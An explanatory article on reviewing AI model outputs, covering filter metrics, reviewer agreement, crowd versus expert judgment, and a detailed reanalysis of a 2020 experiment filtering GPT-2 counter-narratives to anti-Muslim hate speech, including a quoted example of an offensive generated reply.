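# Human Review of AI Model Outputs: Non-Expert Reviewers, Expert Reviewers and the Cost of Each Stage

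## What a review pipeline is and who does the reviewing

A review pipeline is a series of checks that a model's output goes through before anyone publishes it, trains another model on it or acts on it. An organisation has a model write more outputs than it needs, and people or programs then sort them and discard the bad ones. Each output waiting for review is a candidate, and each check is a stage.

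Some non-governmental organisations (NGOs) train staff, called operators, to answer hateful posts with counter-narratives, which are non-aggressive replies built on facts and arguments. Writing these by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to draft them. *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini, 2020) compares several ways of reviewing such drafts and includes some of them. One post declares that Europe is civilised and Muslims should not stay there. A draft reply from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, first calls this a misunderstanding, then states that "Muslims cannot excel at anything". Another draft for the same post asks how anyone can say that about a faith of 1.6 billion people.

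An operator has to tell those two drafts apart, and can accept, edit or discard each one. Editing, which translators call post-editing, makes sense when a draft is nearly right. The first of these two isn't, and fixing it would mean writing a new reply.

### The reviewers and their order

Four kinds of reviewer do this work. A non-expert reviewer has no training in the subject and judges candidates from short instructions and a few examples. This is often a crowd worker, who does small online tasks for small payments. A trained annotator has no professional background in the subject but has spent days or weeks learning the task. An expert reviewer does the underlying work for a living: the NGO operator for counter-narratives, a clinician for medical advice, a mathematician for proofs. An automated filter needs no person at the moment of decision. It may be a classifier, trained on earlier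 verdicts to score each candidate, or an LLM judge, a large language model with written criteria in its prompt. Some people fall between the human categories. A doctoral student labelling political speeches, for example, is something between a trained annotator and an expert.

Pipelines usually put the cheapest reviewer first because the first stage handles every candidate. A program or a group of non-experts reads everything, and experts read what is left. Hopeless drafts take up more of an expert's time than one might think. Specia, Saunders and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Improving the Confidence of Machine Translation Quality Estimates* that a translator may read a bad machine translation many times before deciding to delete it. Reading it and trying to repair it can take longer than translating the sentence from scratch.

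Later reviewers may catch an early stage's false accepts, which are unusable or harmful candidates it let through, but they never see its false rejects, which are usable candidates it threw away. Unless someone occasionally samples the rejected candidates, the organisation won't know how many of them were usable.

### Counting what a filter does

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, of which 300 are usable, and suppose for now that a careful expert could identify those 300. An automated filter passes 400 replies, of which 240 are usable and 160 are not.

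| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of candidates entering a stage that leave it accepted | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |
| False accepts | Unusable candidates that the stage lets through | 160 |
| False rejects | Usable candidates that the stage throws away | 300 − 240 = 60 |
| Precision | Share of accepted candidates that are usable | 240 / 400 = 0.60 |
| Recall | Share of usable candidates that the stage accepts | 240 / 300 = 0.80 |
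| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.69 |

The pass rate alone is little help in judging a filter. A program that picked 400 replies at random would also have a pass rate of 40%, but only about 120 of its picks would be usable, giving a precision of 0.30. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would overrate it at 0.55.

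The expert then reviews the 400 replies that passed the filter. If the expert makes no mistakes and edits nothing, 240 of them pass, a pass rate of 60%. The end-to-end yield is the share of all candidates that pass every stage. It is the product of the pass rates, 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, or 240 of the original 1,000 replies.

The multiplication only works if each pass rate is measured on the material that reaches that stage, because a good filter raises the pass rate of the next reviewer. The same expert would accept 30% of the unfiltered 1,000. Multiplying that 30% by the filter's 40% would predict a yield of 12%, half the true yield.

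### Why precision and recall pull against each other

A classifier gives each candidate a score, and somebody chooses the threshold, the minimum score a candidate needs to pass. Here is the same invented filter at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Passed | Usable among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 285 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Middle | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
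| High | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Usable and unusable replies have overlapping scores, so no single threshold separates them, and choosing one means trading precision against recall. Raising the threshold can only remove accepted replies, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, because the replies just above the old threshold are the most doubtful and are removed first. It may not rise at every step, because when scores are noisy, a small increase in the threshold can remove more good replies than bad.

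In a study by Specia and colleagues, professional translators graded the English-to-Spanish output of three translation systems from 1 (translate it again from scratch) to 4 (fit for purpose). A statistical model then predicted the grades from features such as sentence length and mismatched punctuation. Its predictions missed by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 of a grade on average, and some sentences with a true grade of 1 could be predicted as a 3 and sent to a translator. Specia and colleagues therefore let the user set the share of accepted sentences that must be good, and their method searches a set of already graded sentences for the threshold that achieves it. For targets from 98% down to 80%, precision on new sentences followed the target closely. The lower targets gave a much better combined score for precision and recall, because recall recovered.

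No single setting suited every translator. Fast, experienced translators benefit only from very good drafts, because working from anything less takes them longer than starting from scratch, but slower translators can still benefit from mediocre ones.

### Agreement, with luck taken out

Precision and recall compare a reviewer's decisions with the correct answers. Often nobody knows the correct answers, so the best available check is whether two reviewers agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most candidates are bad, as they often are in a pipeline, because two people who reject nearly everything will almost always agree.

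Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two reviewers each accept 10 of 100 replies. Both accept the same 4, each accepts 6 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 84. They therefore agree on 88%, but two people accepting 10% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, which lowers the score from 0.88 to (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

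The gap between percentage agreement and kappa can be far wider. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records, with 20 observations for each item. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two raters, was only 0.027. Nearly all the answers were the same, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. With so few exceptions in the material, the raters had hardly any opportunity to show that they could recognise one, so the low kappa doesn't prove that they were guessing.

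The kappa a pipeline should aim for is partly a matter of taste. On a common scale, a kappa just above 0.6 counts as "substantial" agreement. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability in the context of Sysmex UN2000 detection*, an article about a laboratory test, sets out a stricter scale by the methodologist McHugh, on which 0.60 to 0.79 is only moderate and strong agreement begins at 0.80. McHugh worried that "substantial" could cover an error rate of around 40%, which no clinical laboratory could accept. The caution seems fair wherever mistakes have serious consequences, although a kappa of 0.6 doesn't mean 40% errors (the two reviewers above had a kappa of 0.33 and disagreed on only 12% of the replies).

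### Where the design came from

Splitting the writer from the checker is older than today's language models. In 2000 Jon Oberlander and Chris Brew proposed a text generator with two modules. *An Implementation of a Flexible Author-Reviewer Model of Generation using Genetic Algorithms* (Manurung, Ritchie and Thompson, 2008) explains that the author module makes sure the text has the right content and the reviewer module makes sure it reads well. The paper adds that some systems of the late 1990s already worked more or less this way, with a rule-based generator as author and a statistical language model as reviewer.

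Manurung and colleagues built a system that wrote verse by repeatedly making random changes to candidate texts and keeping the ones that scored best for metre and meaning. The metre score shows how narrow a reviewer can be. Measured against the rhythm of Hilaire Belloc's poem "The Lion", the poem itself scored 0.787, and an academic sentence about poetry with roughly the right number of syllables still scored 0.539. They also noted that one can define authors and reviewers largely independently of each other. This independence lets an organisation replace a crowd of reviewers with a classifier without changing the model that writes the drafts.

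Machine translation researchers worked on the same idea under the name confidence estimation, which means predicting whether a translation is good without a correct one to compare it with. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, tested methods for this on Chinese-to-English output, for whole sentences and for single words. They first had to propose several definitions of "correct", since it wasn't obvious what the word should mean for a translation. One definition counted the top 5% or 30% of sentences on an automatic score as good. Specia and colleagues later objected that the actual share of good translations need not match these cutoffs, so they had professional translators grade the translations.

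Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then made it possible to buy thousands of judgments from crowd workers in an afternoon. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested the quality of such judgments by repeating five language-labelling jobs that experts had already done, with ten workers labelling every item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

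In one of the jobs, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for overall tone. A single worker was a poorer judge than a single expert, but the average rating from about four workers agreed with the other experts as well as one expert's did. The number of workers needed varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but ten were not quite enough for fear. In another job, workers chose which sense of "president" a sentence used, and their majority vote differed from the expert label in one of 177 cases. In that case the expert label was wrong, because it identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company in a sentence about his visit to Libya.

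Snow and colleagues also got more accurate results from the same votes by testing workers on a few items with known answers and weighting their votes by how accurate they were. In a simple version of the rule, a worker who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). A worker who is right half the time therefore gets a weight of zero, and the vote of a worker who is usually wrong counts toward the opposite answer. A worker with 90% accuracy outweighs five workers with 60% accuracy combined. A fuller version of the method improved accuracy by about four percentage points on one task and three on another.

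These encouraging results come from tasks in which workers choose from fixed options or give a number. They also depend on workers making different mistakes, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If no one in the crowd knows that a statistic in a draft reply is false, collecting more votes won't help.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students (themselves) annotate texts from 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The crowd workers did clearly worse. The models also tended to disagree on the texts that the students disagreed on, and clearer instructions increased agreement among all the annotators.

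That last finding complicates the arithmetic above, which relied on an expert being able to say which 300 replies were usable. Careful people disagree about some candidates, so a "false accept" may just be a reply that this particular expert wouldn't have sent.

### Which mistake hurts

Most of these measures ignore how serious each error is, including F1, which favours the middle threshold in the invented example. For an NGO answering hate speech, a false accept can do far more harm than a false reject. A false reject loses a decent reply, which the model can replace in seconds. A false accept that gets past the last stage could put an insult to Muslims online under the name of an organisation that exists to defend them, and deleting it afterwards wouldn't undo any hurt to people who had read it.

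Content is safety-relevant in a review pipeline when a wrong acceptance can injure a person, while a wrong rejection usually only means producing another draft. If nobody checks the replies after the filter, the high threshold looks much better than one would expect from its F1 of 0.45. It accepts 10 bad replies, compared with 160 at the middle threshold, but rejects 210 usable drafts. If a careful expert reviews the replies at the end, the middle threshold becomes easier to defend, because the expert will stop most of its false accepts and lose only some minutes doing so.

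The reasoning does not apply when the candidates are texts that people wrote themselves. A social media platform that filters posts also accepts and rejects text, but a false reject there removes something a person wanted to say, and no model can supply a replacement. Tekiroğlu and colleagues mention that platforms are accused of censorship and overblocking when they delete posts or suspend accounts. Some platforms instead hide posts from search results, which is known as shadow-banning. A strict threshold on such a filter protects some people but silences others, so its false rejects also need to be counted as harm.

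## One experiment, three filters: reviewing a model's replies to hate speech

Tekiroğlu and colleagues wanted a model that could draft counter-narratives for NGO operators, and training one takes thousands of example replies. In 2020, the available collections were either large but repetitive or good but small. The experiment tested whether a model could write the missing examples, and how best to filter them before an operator spent time on them.

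### Why good examples were scarce

Crowd workers had written the largest collection of replies. For *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) took conversations from Reddit and from Gab, a network that many users blocked from Twitter had moved to. They paid 926 Mechanical Turk workers to mark the hateful posts and write replies of up to 140 characters. The workers wrote about 41,700 replies. Their instructions ruled out anything as general as "Please do not say that", but many still used a few formulas. They named the offensive word and asked the user to stop using it, called the post racist or sexist, or said they understood the user's frustration before objecting to the language.

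NGOs produced the good, small collection. For *CONAN*, Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2019) gathered at least 111 operators from three organisations in Britain, France and Italy. A reply took about eight minutes to write, and a pilot session showed that operators were no longer effective after three hours. More than 500 hours of work produced 4,078 pairs of hateful post and reply, all concerning hatred of Muslims, of which 1,288 were in English. The NGOs' trainers and operators wrote the hateful posts themselves, as typical examples of what they see online. Hired annotators then paraphrased the posts and translated the French and Italian pairs into English, which brought the total to about 15,000 pairs but added no new arguments to the replies.

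Tekiroğlu and colleagues took 100 random pairs from each of the two collections and sorted the replies by type of argument. Seventy-six of the crowd-written replies only denounced the post, and another 10 added a simple argument. Only 10 of the NGO-written replies were pure denunciation, while 81 used other, generally richer arguments. For example, when a post called every Muslim a potential terrorist, one operator answered that "Every Muslim is also a potential peacemaker, doctor, philanthropist". A third collection held replies that ordinary users had posted on social media, and half of those sampled were hostile.

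Data written by operators has stayed rare. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 74 studies in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2025) and found that researchers used expert-written replies less than any other kind. Nearly half of the studies reused an existing collection, and two thirds of those used CONAN or one of its successors.

### A model that wrote both halves

Tekiroğlu and colleagues generated replies with the medium-sized version of GPT-2, which has 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned one version on the crowd-written pairs and another on the NGO-written pairs, which means they continued the model's training on each small, specialised collection. Each training example was a hateful post followed by its reply, with markers showing where each began and ended. After training, either version could generate a reply to a new post.

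They chose each word by nucleus sampling with a setting of 0.9. At each step, the program picks at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to 90%. This makes the output more varied than always picking the most likely word would, while excluding the very unlikely words that would make the text incoherent.

The researchers used the version of GPT-2 trained on NGO replies because it repeated itself less and copied less from its training data. After answering a post, it went on to write new hateful posts and replies to them, with all the markers in place. The researchers discarded the reply to the original post and kept the extra pairs, about 2,700 in all (the published counts add up to 2,770). Using generated posts avoided a problem with collections of tweets, which researchers can usually share only as lists of tweet IDs and which shrink as users delete posts.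 It also meant that no real person had posted the messages the operators were answering.

### Two thresholds on the same scores

Three non-expert reviewers screened the pairs. They received a short description of a suitable reply and 20 scored examples, along with the advice to go by intuition and not overthink. They scored each reply from 0 to 3:

- 0: not suitable
- 1: suitable after small changes, for instance to the grammar
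- 2: suitable
- 3: extremely good

Two of the three reviewers scored each pair. They could also discard a pair because the hateful post itself made no sense.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores 2 or higher | 276 | 10.0% |
| Both scores 1 or higher, at least one of them a 1 | 626 | 22.6% |
| At least one 0 | 1,723 | 62.2% |
| Hateful post malformed | 145 | 5.2% |

The strict filter passed only the 276 pairs in the first row. The loose filter passed the first two rows, 902 pairs (32.6%). Under both filters, either reviewer could remove a pair by giving it a 0, even if the other had given it a 3. Tekiroğlu and colleagues don't report how often that happened, and they give no kappa or other measure of agreement between the reviewers.

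The published samples suggest what the thresholds did. One generated post says that girls and boys "are brainwashed by the same people". An unfiltered reply was "That's why most religions end well", which doesn't answer anything. A reply that met the loose threshold was "Mindless Hate and fear mongering divide and conquer", which an operator could repair. One that met the strict threshold, "Mindless Hate and fear mongering do not help anyone", is fine but would suit almost any other hateful post equally well.

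### A classifier in place of the reviewers

The automated filter was ALBERT, a 2019 language model that researchers use to classify text. It was originally trained partly to judge whether two passages were in the right order, which suits a task where a reply has to follow from a post. Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained it further on 1,373 good pairs and 1,373 bad ones. Most of the bad pairs had received a 0 from a reviewer. The researchers also paired 50 hateful posts with themselves and 50 with other hateful posts, to teach the classifier to reject replies that repeat the post or add more hatred.

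The 1,373 good pairs were a mixture of NGO-written pairs and pairs that had passed the strict filter. Only 276 pairs had passed that filter, so at least 1,097 of the good pairs came from the NGO collection. Most of the good replies were therefore by people, while nearly all the bad ones were by GPT-2, so a classifier could do well in training just by recognising GPT-2's style.

The shortcut wouldn't have helped on the test set, because GPT-2 had written all the replies in it. Non-experts had judged 101 of the test pairs good and 101 bad, by the same procedure as before. ALBERT had a precision of 0.74, a recall of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.73. BERT, the older model it was based on, had an F1 of 0.67.

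The researchers chose the classifier version by its F1 score. They had considered choosing the one with the highest precision, which seems reasonable when a model can always write more drafts, but very precise versions had learned to favour generic replies such as "Evidence please?". The chosen version passed 40.2% of the pairs it screened.

### What the operators accepted

Five operators from an NGO then judged 80 pairs each. The pairs came from four conditions: no filter, the loose filter, the classifier and the strict filter. The order of the conditions was random so that fatigue or practice wouldn't favour one of them. An operator could accept a reply unchanged, edit it, or discard it if it was irrelevant or needed a complete rewrite. The acceptance figures below include edited replies.

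| Filter before the operators | Passed to operators | Accepted by operators | End-to-end yield | Share of usable pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45% | 45% | 100% |
| Loose | 33% | 54% | 18% | 39% |
| Classifier | 40% | 63% | 25% | 56% |
| Strict | 10% | 72% | 7% | 16% |

Tekiroğlu and colleagues report the first two columns of figures, and the other two follow by arithmetic. The loose filter's yield is 0.326 × 0.54, or about 0.176. Operators accepted 45% of the unfiltered pairs, so the loose filter kept 0.176 / 0.45, or 39%, of the pairs they could have used. This is the filter's recall if the operators' verdicts are treated as correct.

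The calculation assumes that the unfiltered pairs the operators saw are typical of the whole pool, and that an operator judges a pair the same way whatever else is on the list. An operator who has just read twenty good replies might become harder to please, which would make a strict filter look worse than it is. The researchers had trained the classifier on the original pool and took its pairs from outside that pool, so the 56% also holds only if the new pairs were about as good as the old ones.

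If these assumptions are roughly right, the filters rejected many usable pairs. Of 1,000 unfiltered pairs, operators would accept 450. The strict filter passes 100, of which operators accept 72, so 378 of the 900 rejected pairs are usable. That is 42%, only slightly below the 45% in the unfiltered pool. For the loose filter, the figure is 41%. The classifier did better, since only about 33% of the pairs it rejected were usable.

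The expert operators accepted many replies that non-experts had rejected, probably in part because the two groups used different criteria. The operators could edit a reply and were told to discard only the hopeless ones. The non-experts could give a score for replies that needed small changes, but they were going by intuition, and any one of them could reject a pair alone. "Usable" in the table therefore means that an operator accepted the reply, with or without edits. Counting only the replies accepted unchanged might favour the strict filter more, but the published acceptance rates don't separate them from the edited ones.

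The edits were light in every condition. Tekiroğlu and colleagues measured them with HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate, which divides the number of edits by the length of the text. The averages were between 0.1 and 0.2, or two to four edits in a reply of 20 words, and fell slightly as the filters became stricter. Translation researchers had proposed 0.4 as the limit of acceptable effort. The operators evidently edited replies that were easy to fix and discarded the rest.

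The classifier looks better than the loose filter because it passed more pairs and operators accepted a larger share of them. It did slightly worse than its test scores predicted, though. In a pool where 45% of the pairs are usable, a classifier with ALBERT's precision and recall on the balanced test set should pass about 47% of the pairs, and operators should accept about 70% of those. It actually passed 40%, and operators accepted 63% of those. The gap could be chance, but I would expect some drop because non-experts labelled the test set, while operators judged these pairs.

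A yield of 7% is manageable in itself, since GPT-2 could write another thousand pairs at little expense. Stricter filtering also saved the operators time on each finished reply, although the non-experts spent far more time than the operators saved. The replies also lost variety, which was the more lasting damage.

### How the replies became more alike

Tekiroğlu and colleagues measured variety in two ways. The first measure, the repetition rate, comes from machine translation. Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico (2014), in *The Repetition Rate of Text as a Predictor of the Effectiveness*, wanted to predict whether a translation system that learns from a translator's corrections would improve on a given document. Such a system is more likely to improve when the document repeats phrases.

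To calculate the rate, one slides a window of 1,000 words along the text and lists the distinct single words in it, then the distinct sequences of two, three and four words. For each length, r is the share of those distinct items that occur more than once in the window, pooled over all the windows. The repetition rate is the geometric mean of the four shares:

RR = (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄)^(1/4)

Suppose 20% of the distinct words in a text recur, along with 5% of the two-word sequences, 1% of the three-word sequences and 0.3% of the four-word sequences. The repetition rate is the geometric mean of these figures, about 0.023, or 2.3 as a percentage, which is evidently how Tekiroğlu and colleagues report it. An ordinary average would give 6.6% and would depend mostly on single words, which recur in any text. The geometric mean gives more influence to the longer sequences, whose repetition shows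 that somebody is reusing a phrase. The fixed window makes texts of different lengths comparable, since longer texts would otherwise tend to contain more repeats.

The second measure, novelty, compares each generated reply with the training data. It comes from Wang and Wan (2018), in *SentiGAN*, who used it to check whether a model that wrote short reviews was copying them. The comparison uses Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. One finds the training text most similar to the new reply and subtracts that similarity from 1:

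novelty = 1 − (highest Jaccard similarity to any training text)

Say the new reply is "How can you say that about an entire faith?" and the closest training reply is "How can you say this about an entire religion?" The two replies use eleven different words and share seven of them, a similarity of 0.64. Novelty is one minus similarity, so it is 0.36 here and would be 0 for an exact copy.

| Condition | Repetition rate | Novelty |
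|---|---|---|
| Operators writing unaided | 2.72 | n/a |
| No filter | 3.56 | 0.73 |
| Loose filter | 4.31 | 0.70 |
| Classifier | 4.48 | 0.68 |
| Strict filter | 5.70 | 0.65 |

Repetition was 60% higher with the strict filter than with no filter. It was even higher than the 4.83 rate in the crowd-written collection, whose sameness was one reason for running the experiment.

Tekiroğlu and colleagues read the filtered replies and found many more generic ones in the strict condition. Some just called the post untrue, and others asked how anyone could condemn a whole religion. They attribute this to reviewers agreeing more easily on such replies. It's hard to object to "This is not true" as an answer to a hateful claim. A specific argument gives each reviewer something to doubt, and under the strict filter one doubtful reviewer is enough to reject the reply.

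Requiring two approvals makes the effect stronger. Suppose, using invented percentages, that each reviewer would give a 2 or better to 60% of generic replies and 30% of specific ones, and that reviewers decide independently. A single reviewer would pass generic replies at twice the rate of specific ones. Two reviewers would pass 36% of generic replies and 9% of specific ones, four times the rate. Any preference that reviewers share will have a larger effect on which replies pass as a pipeline requires more approvals.

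Two published samples answer the post about Europe being civilised. The strict condition's reply is the question about a faith of 1.6 billion people. The classifier condition's reply is that Muslims "have been a part of the European society for centuries", followed by their role in its institutions and in nineteenth-century politics. The second reply offers an undecided reader much more. It also makes historical claims that need checking, and a non-expert going by intuition could reasonably hesitate over it. The classifier can't check them either. It may have let more such replies through because operators, who argue in this style, wrote most of its good examples, although its repetition rate was no better than the loose filter's.

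Both measures count words without accounting for meaning. Tekiroğlu and colleagues give the example of "Any source?" and "Do you have a link?", which make the same request without sharing a word. Neither measure would detect that repetition, so the range of arguments may have narrowed more than the table suggests, or less.

NGO operators who post the same sentence under one message after another lose credibility. The replies were also meant to become training data, and a model seems to pick up the repetitiveness of its examples. The version of GPT-2 trained on crowd-written replies had a repetition rate of 5.89, against 3.23 for the version trained on NGO-written ones. A model trained on the strict filter's output would probably be repetitive too, though the 2020 experiment ended before training one.

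### How much the figures can bear

All the acceptance rates are based on verdicts from five operators at one organisation, and Tekiroğlu and colleagues ran no significance tests on them. If the 400 verdicts were split evenly, each rate rests on 100 and has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The difference between 45% with no filter and 72% with the strict one is too large to put down to chance, but the difference between 54% for the loose filter and 63% for the classifier could be due to chance. The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because verdicts from the same operator tend to resemble each other.

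The finding that the strict filter wasted most of the usable replies is more reliable than the ranking of the classifier above the loose filter. The strict filter passed only 10% of the pairs, so its yield could have been at most 10%, compared with the 45% available without a filter. The classifier's pairs and the loose filter's pairs came from different pools. If the classifier's pool happened to contain better drafts, that alone could have raised both its pass rate and the operators' acceptance rate.

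The variety figures may be based on even less text. If Tekiroğlu and colleagues calculated them from the replies that operators finished, there would have been about 72 replies in the strict condition. At about 20 words each, those replies would fill less than one and a half of the 1,000-word windows needed to calculate the repetition rate. Still, repetition rose and novelty fell across all four conditions, and the generic replies were obvious to the people reading them.

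Each pair also went to only one operator, so nobody knows how often a second operator would have disagreed. The operators did answer hate speech as part of their work, though. Dinkar and colleagues found that counterspeech researchers sometimes use "expert" for NGO workers and sometimes for academics in computing or linguistics. In 26 of the works the team reviewed, the people judging or labelling the replies were the researchers themselves or other academics.

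Tekiroğlu and colleagues use the word "crowd" for the filtering stage and the time it took, but the scores came from three non-expert annotators. Three people can't show how much quality would vary across hundreds of marketplace workers, some of them careless, and they can share a quirk that a larger group would have averaged out. For its next project, the same research group trained its reviewers first, as *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (2021) describes.

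The age of the model affects the percentages more than anything else, since GPT-2 is long obsolete. In more recent work, such as *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), NGO operators and fact-checkers edit drafts from a modern large language model, which presumably rarely produces replies as incoherent as "most religions end well". Better drafts make a strict filter harder to justify. If operators could use 90 drafts in every 100, a filter that passed 10 would discard at least 80 usable ones.

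The experiment also didn't count harmful replies separately. Each reply an operator discarded added one to the total, whether it was nonsense or an insult to Muslims. The acceptance rates therefore can't show whether any filter was better at stopping replies that would have hurt someone.

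## How non-expert reviewers screen outputs

One reason the non-expert filters of 2020 rejected so many usable replies was probably that either reviewer could reject a reply alone. An organisation that sets up a screening stage has to decide whether to allow this, what to ask reviewers, how many people to ask and how to tell whether they are paying attention.

### The question and the scale

Reviewers with short instructions may judge something other than what they were asked to judge. In the DICES-350 dataset, 123 people rated whether the chatbot's reply was safe in each of 350 conversations. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a few readable rules to each rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters judged the whole exchange, calling a conversation unsafe because the user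 had written something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely.

Other disagreements came from gaps in the instructions. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't cover them, and Oesterling and colleagues think the raters who objected to changing the subject have a point. Better wording would help the people who misread the task, but someone has to set a policy for the evasive replies, and collecting more votes would not solve either problem.

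Narrow questions, such as "Does this reply insult a group of people?", are easier for non-expert reviewers to answer consistently than broad ones, such as "Is this reply suitable?" However, it takes several narrow questions to cover everything that makes a reply suitable.

Reviewers can answer yes or no, or give a score. Scores keep more information. With the four-point scale of 2020, the researchers could apply both a loose and a strict threshold after one round of reviewing. But people use scales differently. Parameswaran, Boyd and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Crowd-Powered Rating and Filtering Algorithms*, studied an online Stanford course in which about 1,000 students marked each other's work from 0 to 5. A typical student's marks differed from the staff's by about 0.7 of a point, and over a third of the students marked too low on average. If a candidate needs a minimum score from every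 reviewer, the harshest reviewer decides whether it passes.

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy also takes more work on a graded scale. Two numbers describe a yes/no reviewer's accuracy: the share of usable candidates they pass and the share of unusable candidates they pass. A six-point scale requires a table of 36 numbers, which gives the chance of each possible mark for each correct mark.

### Combining the votes

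Suppose 45% of candidates are usable, as in the unfiltered pool of 2020, and a hypothetical reviewer passes 60% of the usable ones and 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, this reviewer passes 270 usable and 165 unusable ones. If a second reviewer of the same quality must also approve, 162 usable and about 50 unusable candidates remain. The table also shows results for some other rules, assuming that reviewers make mistakes independently.

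| Rule for passing a candidate | Pass rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer says yes | 43.5% | 62% | 60% |
| Either of two says yes | 66% | 57% | 84% |
| Both of two say yes | 21% | 77% | 36% |
| At least two of three say yes | 41% | 71% | 65% |
| All three say yes | 11% | 87% | 22% |
| At least three of five say yes | 40% | 77% | 68% |

A majority vote of five reviewers has the same precision as requiring two reviewers to agree, and nearly twice the recall, but it takes five judgments per candidate instead of two. When drafts cost almost nothing, the pair can still be the better choice because it needs about 12 judgments per usable reply instead of 16, as long as the organisation can accept the sameness that unanimity produced in 2020.

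Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much each vote changes the probability that a candidate is usable. The calculation is simplest with odds, which are that probability divided by the probability that the candidate isn't usable. Before any votes, the odds are 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. Usable candidates are twice as likely as unusable ones to get a yes (60% against 30%), so each yes doubles the odds. Each no multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57.

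odds after voting = 0.82 × 2^(number of yeses) × 0.57^(number of noes)

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability. Two yeses give odds of 3.27 and a probability of 77%, which is the precision in the table. One yes and one no give 48%, close to the starting 45%. After two noes the probability is still 21%, so about one in five of the candidates that both reviewers reject is usable. Reaching 95% takes five yeses in a row, which only 8% of usable candidates would get.

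In 2008, Snow and colleagues calculated their workers' weights the same way, using logarithms to turn the multiplication into a sum of votes.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose the second reviewer always gives the same answer as the first on half of the candidates and judges the other half independently. Requiring both approvals then gives a precision of 67%, not 77%. If the second reviewer agreed with the first on every candidate, the second vote would add nothing.

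A second approval can even make the output worse. Suppose a third of the unusable replies contain a false but plausible statistic, and each reviewer passes 90% of those but catches every other unusable reply. A single reviewer still passes 30% of unusable replies, as before. But two reviewers both pass 81% of the replies with a false statistic, which is 27% of all unusable replies instead of 9%. If their mistakes on good replies remain independent, the second reviewer still cuts recall to 36%. Precision falls to 52%, compared with 62% for one reviewer.

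Shared mistakes of this kind seem to occur in practice. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a safety test in 13 language settings from national and regional AI rules. To check its labels, they had paid participants recruited through the online service Prolific judge whether each text broke a given rule. Individual participants agreed with the dataset's label 88.1% of the time on simple requests to a chatbot, but only 72.6% of the time on chatbot responses, which the researchers had deliberately made borderline.

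Ten workers judged each of 260 responses, and the majority matched the label on 82.7% of them. If each worker were right 72.6% of the time and their mistakes were independent, more than half of the ten would be right on about 89% of responses. With a sample this size, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so some responses probably misled most of their readers. But the labels came from five language models, so in some of these cases the workers may have been right and the label wrong.

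### When to stop asking

Collecting a fixed number of votes wastes money even when reviewers are independent, because the outcome can be decided before everyone has voted. Asking reviewers in turn and stopping at that point gives the same decisions with fewer judgments. If two people must approve, a no from the first rejects the candidate, so the running example needs an average of 1.4 judgments per candidate instead of two. With a majority of five, voting can stop once three people agree, which lowers the average from five judgments to four.

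*CrowdScreen* (Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that looks for the screening rule that asks the fewest questions on average. The organisation sets a maximum number of questions per candidate and a limit on the overall share of wrong decisions, and the rule must stay within both. The method also needs estimates of the selectivity, meaning the share of candidates that are usable (45% in the paper's running example), and of two error rates: how often a reviewer accepts an unusable candidate (30%) and how often they reject a usable one (40%).

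One can picture the rule as a grid that counts the yeses and noes so far. A candidate starts in the corner with no votes and moves one step with each answer. At every point, the rule is to accept, reject or ask someone else. For the running example, the probability that a candidate is usable at each point is:

| | 0 noes | 1 no | 2 noes | 3 noes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 yeses | 45% | 32% | 21% | 13% |
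| 1 yes | 62% | 48% | 35% | 23% |
| 2 yeses | 77% | 65% | 52% | 38% |
| 3 yeses | 87% | 79% | 68% | 55% |

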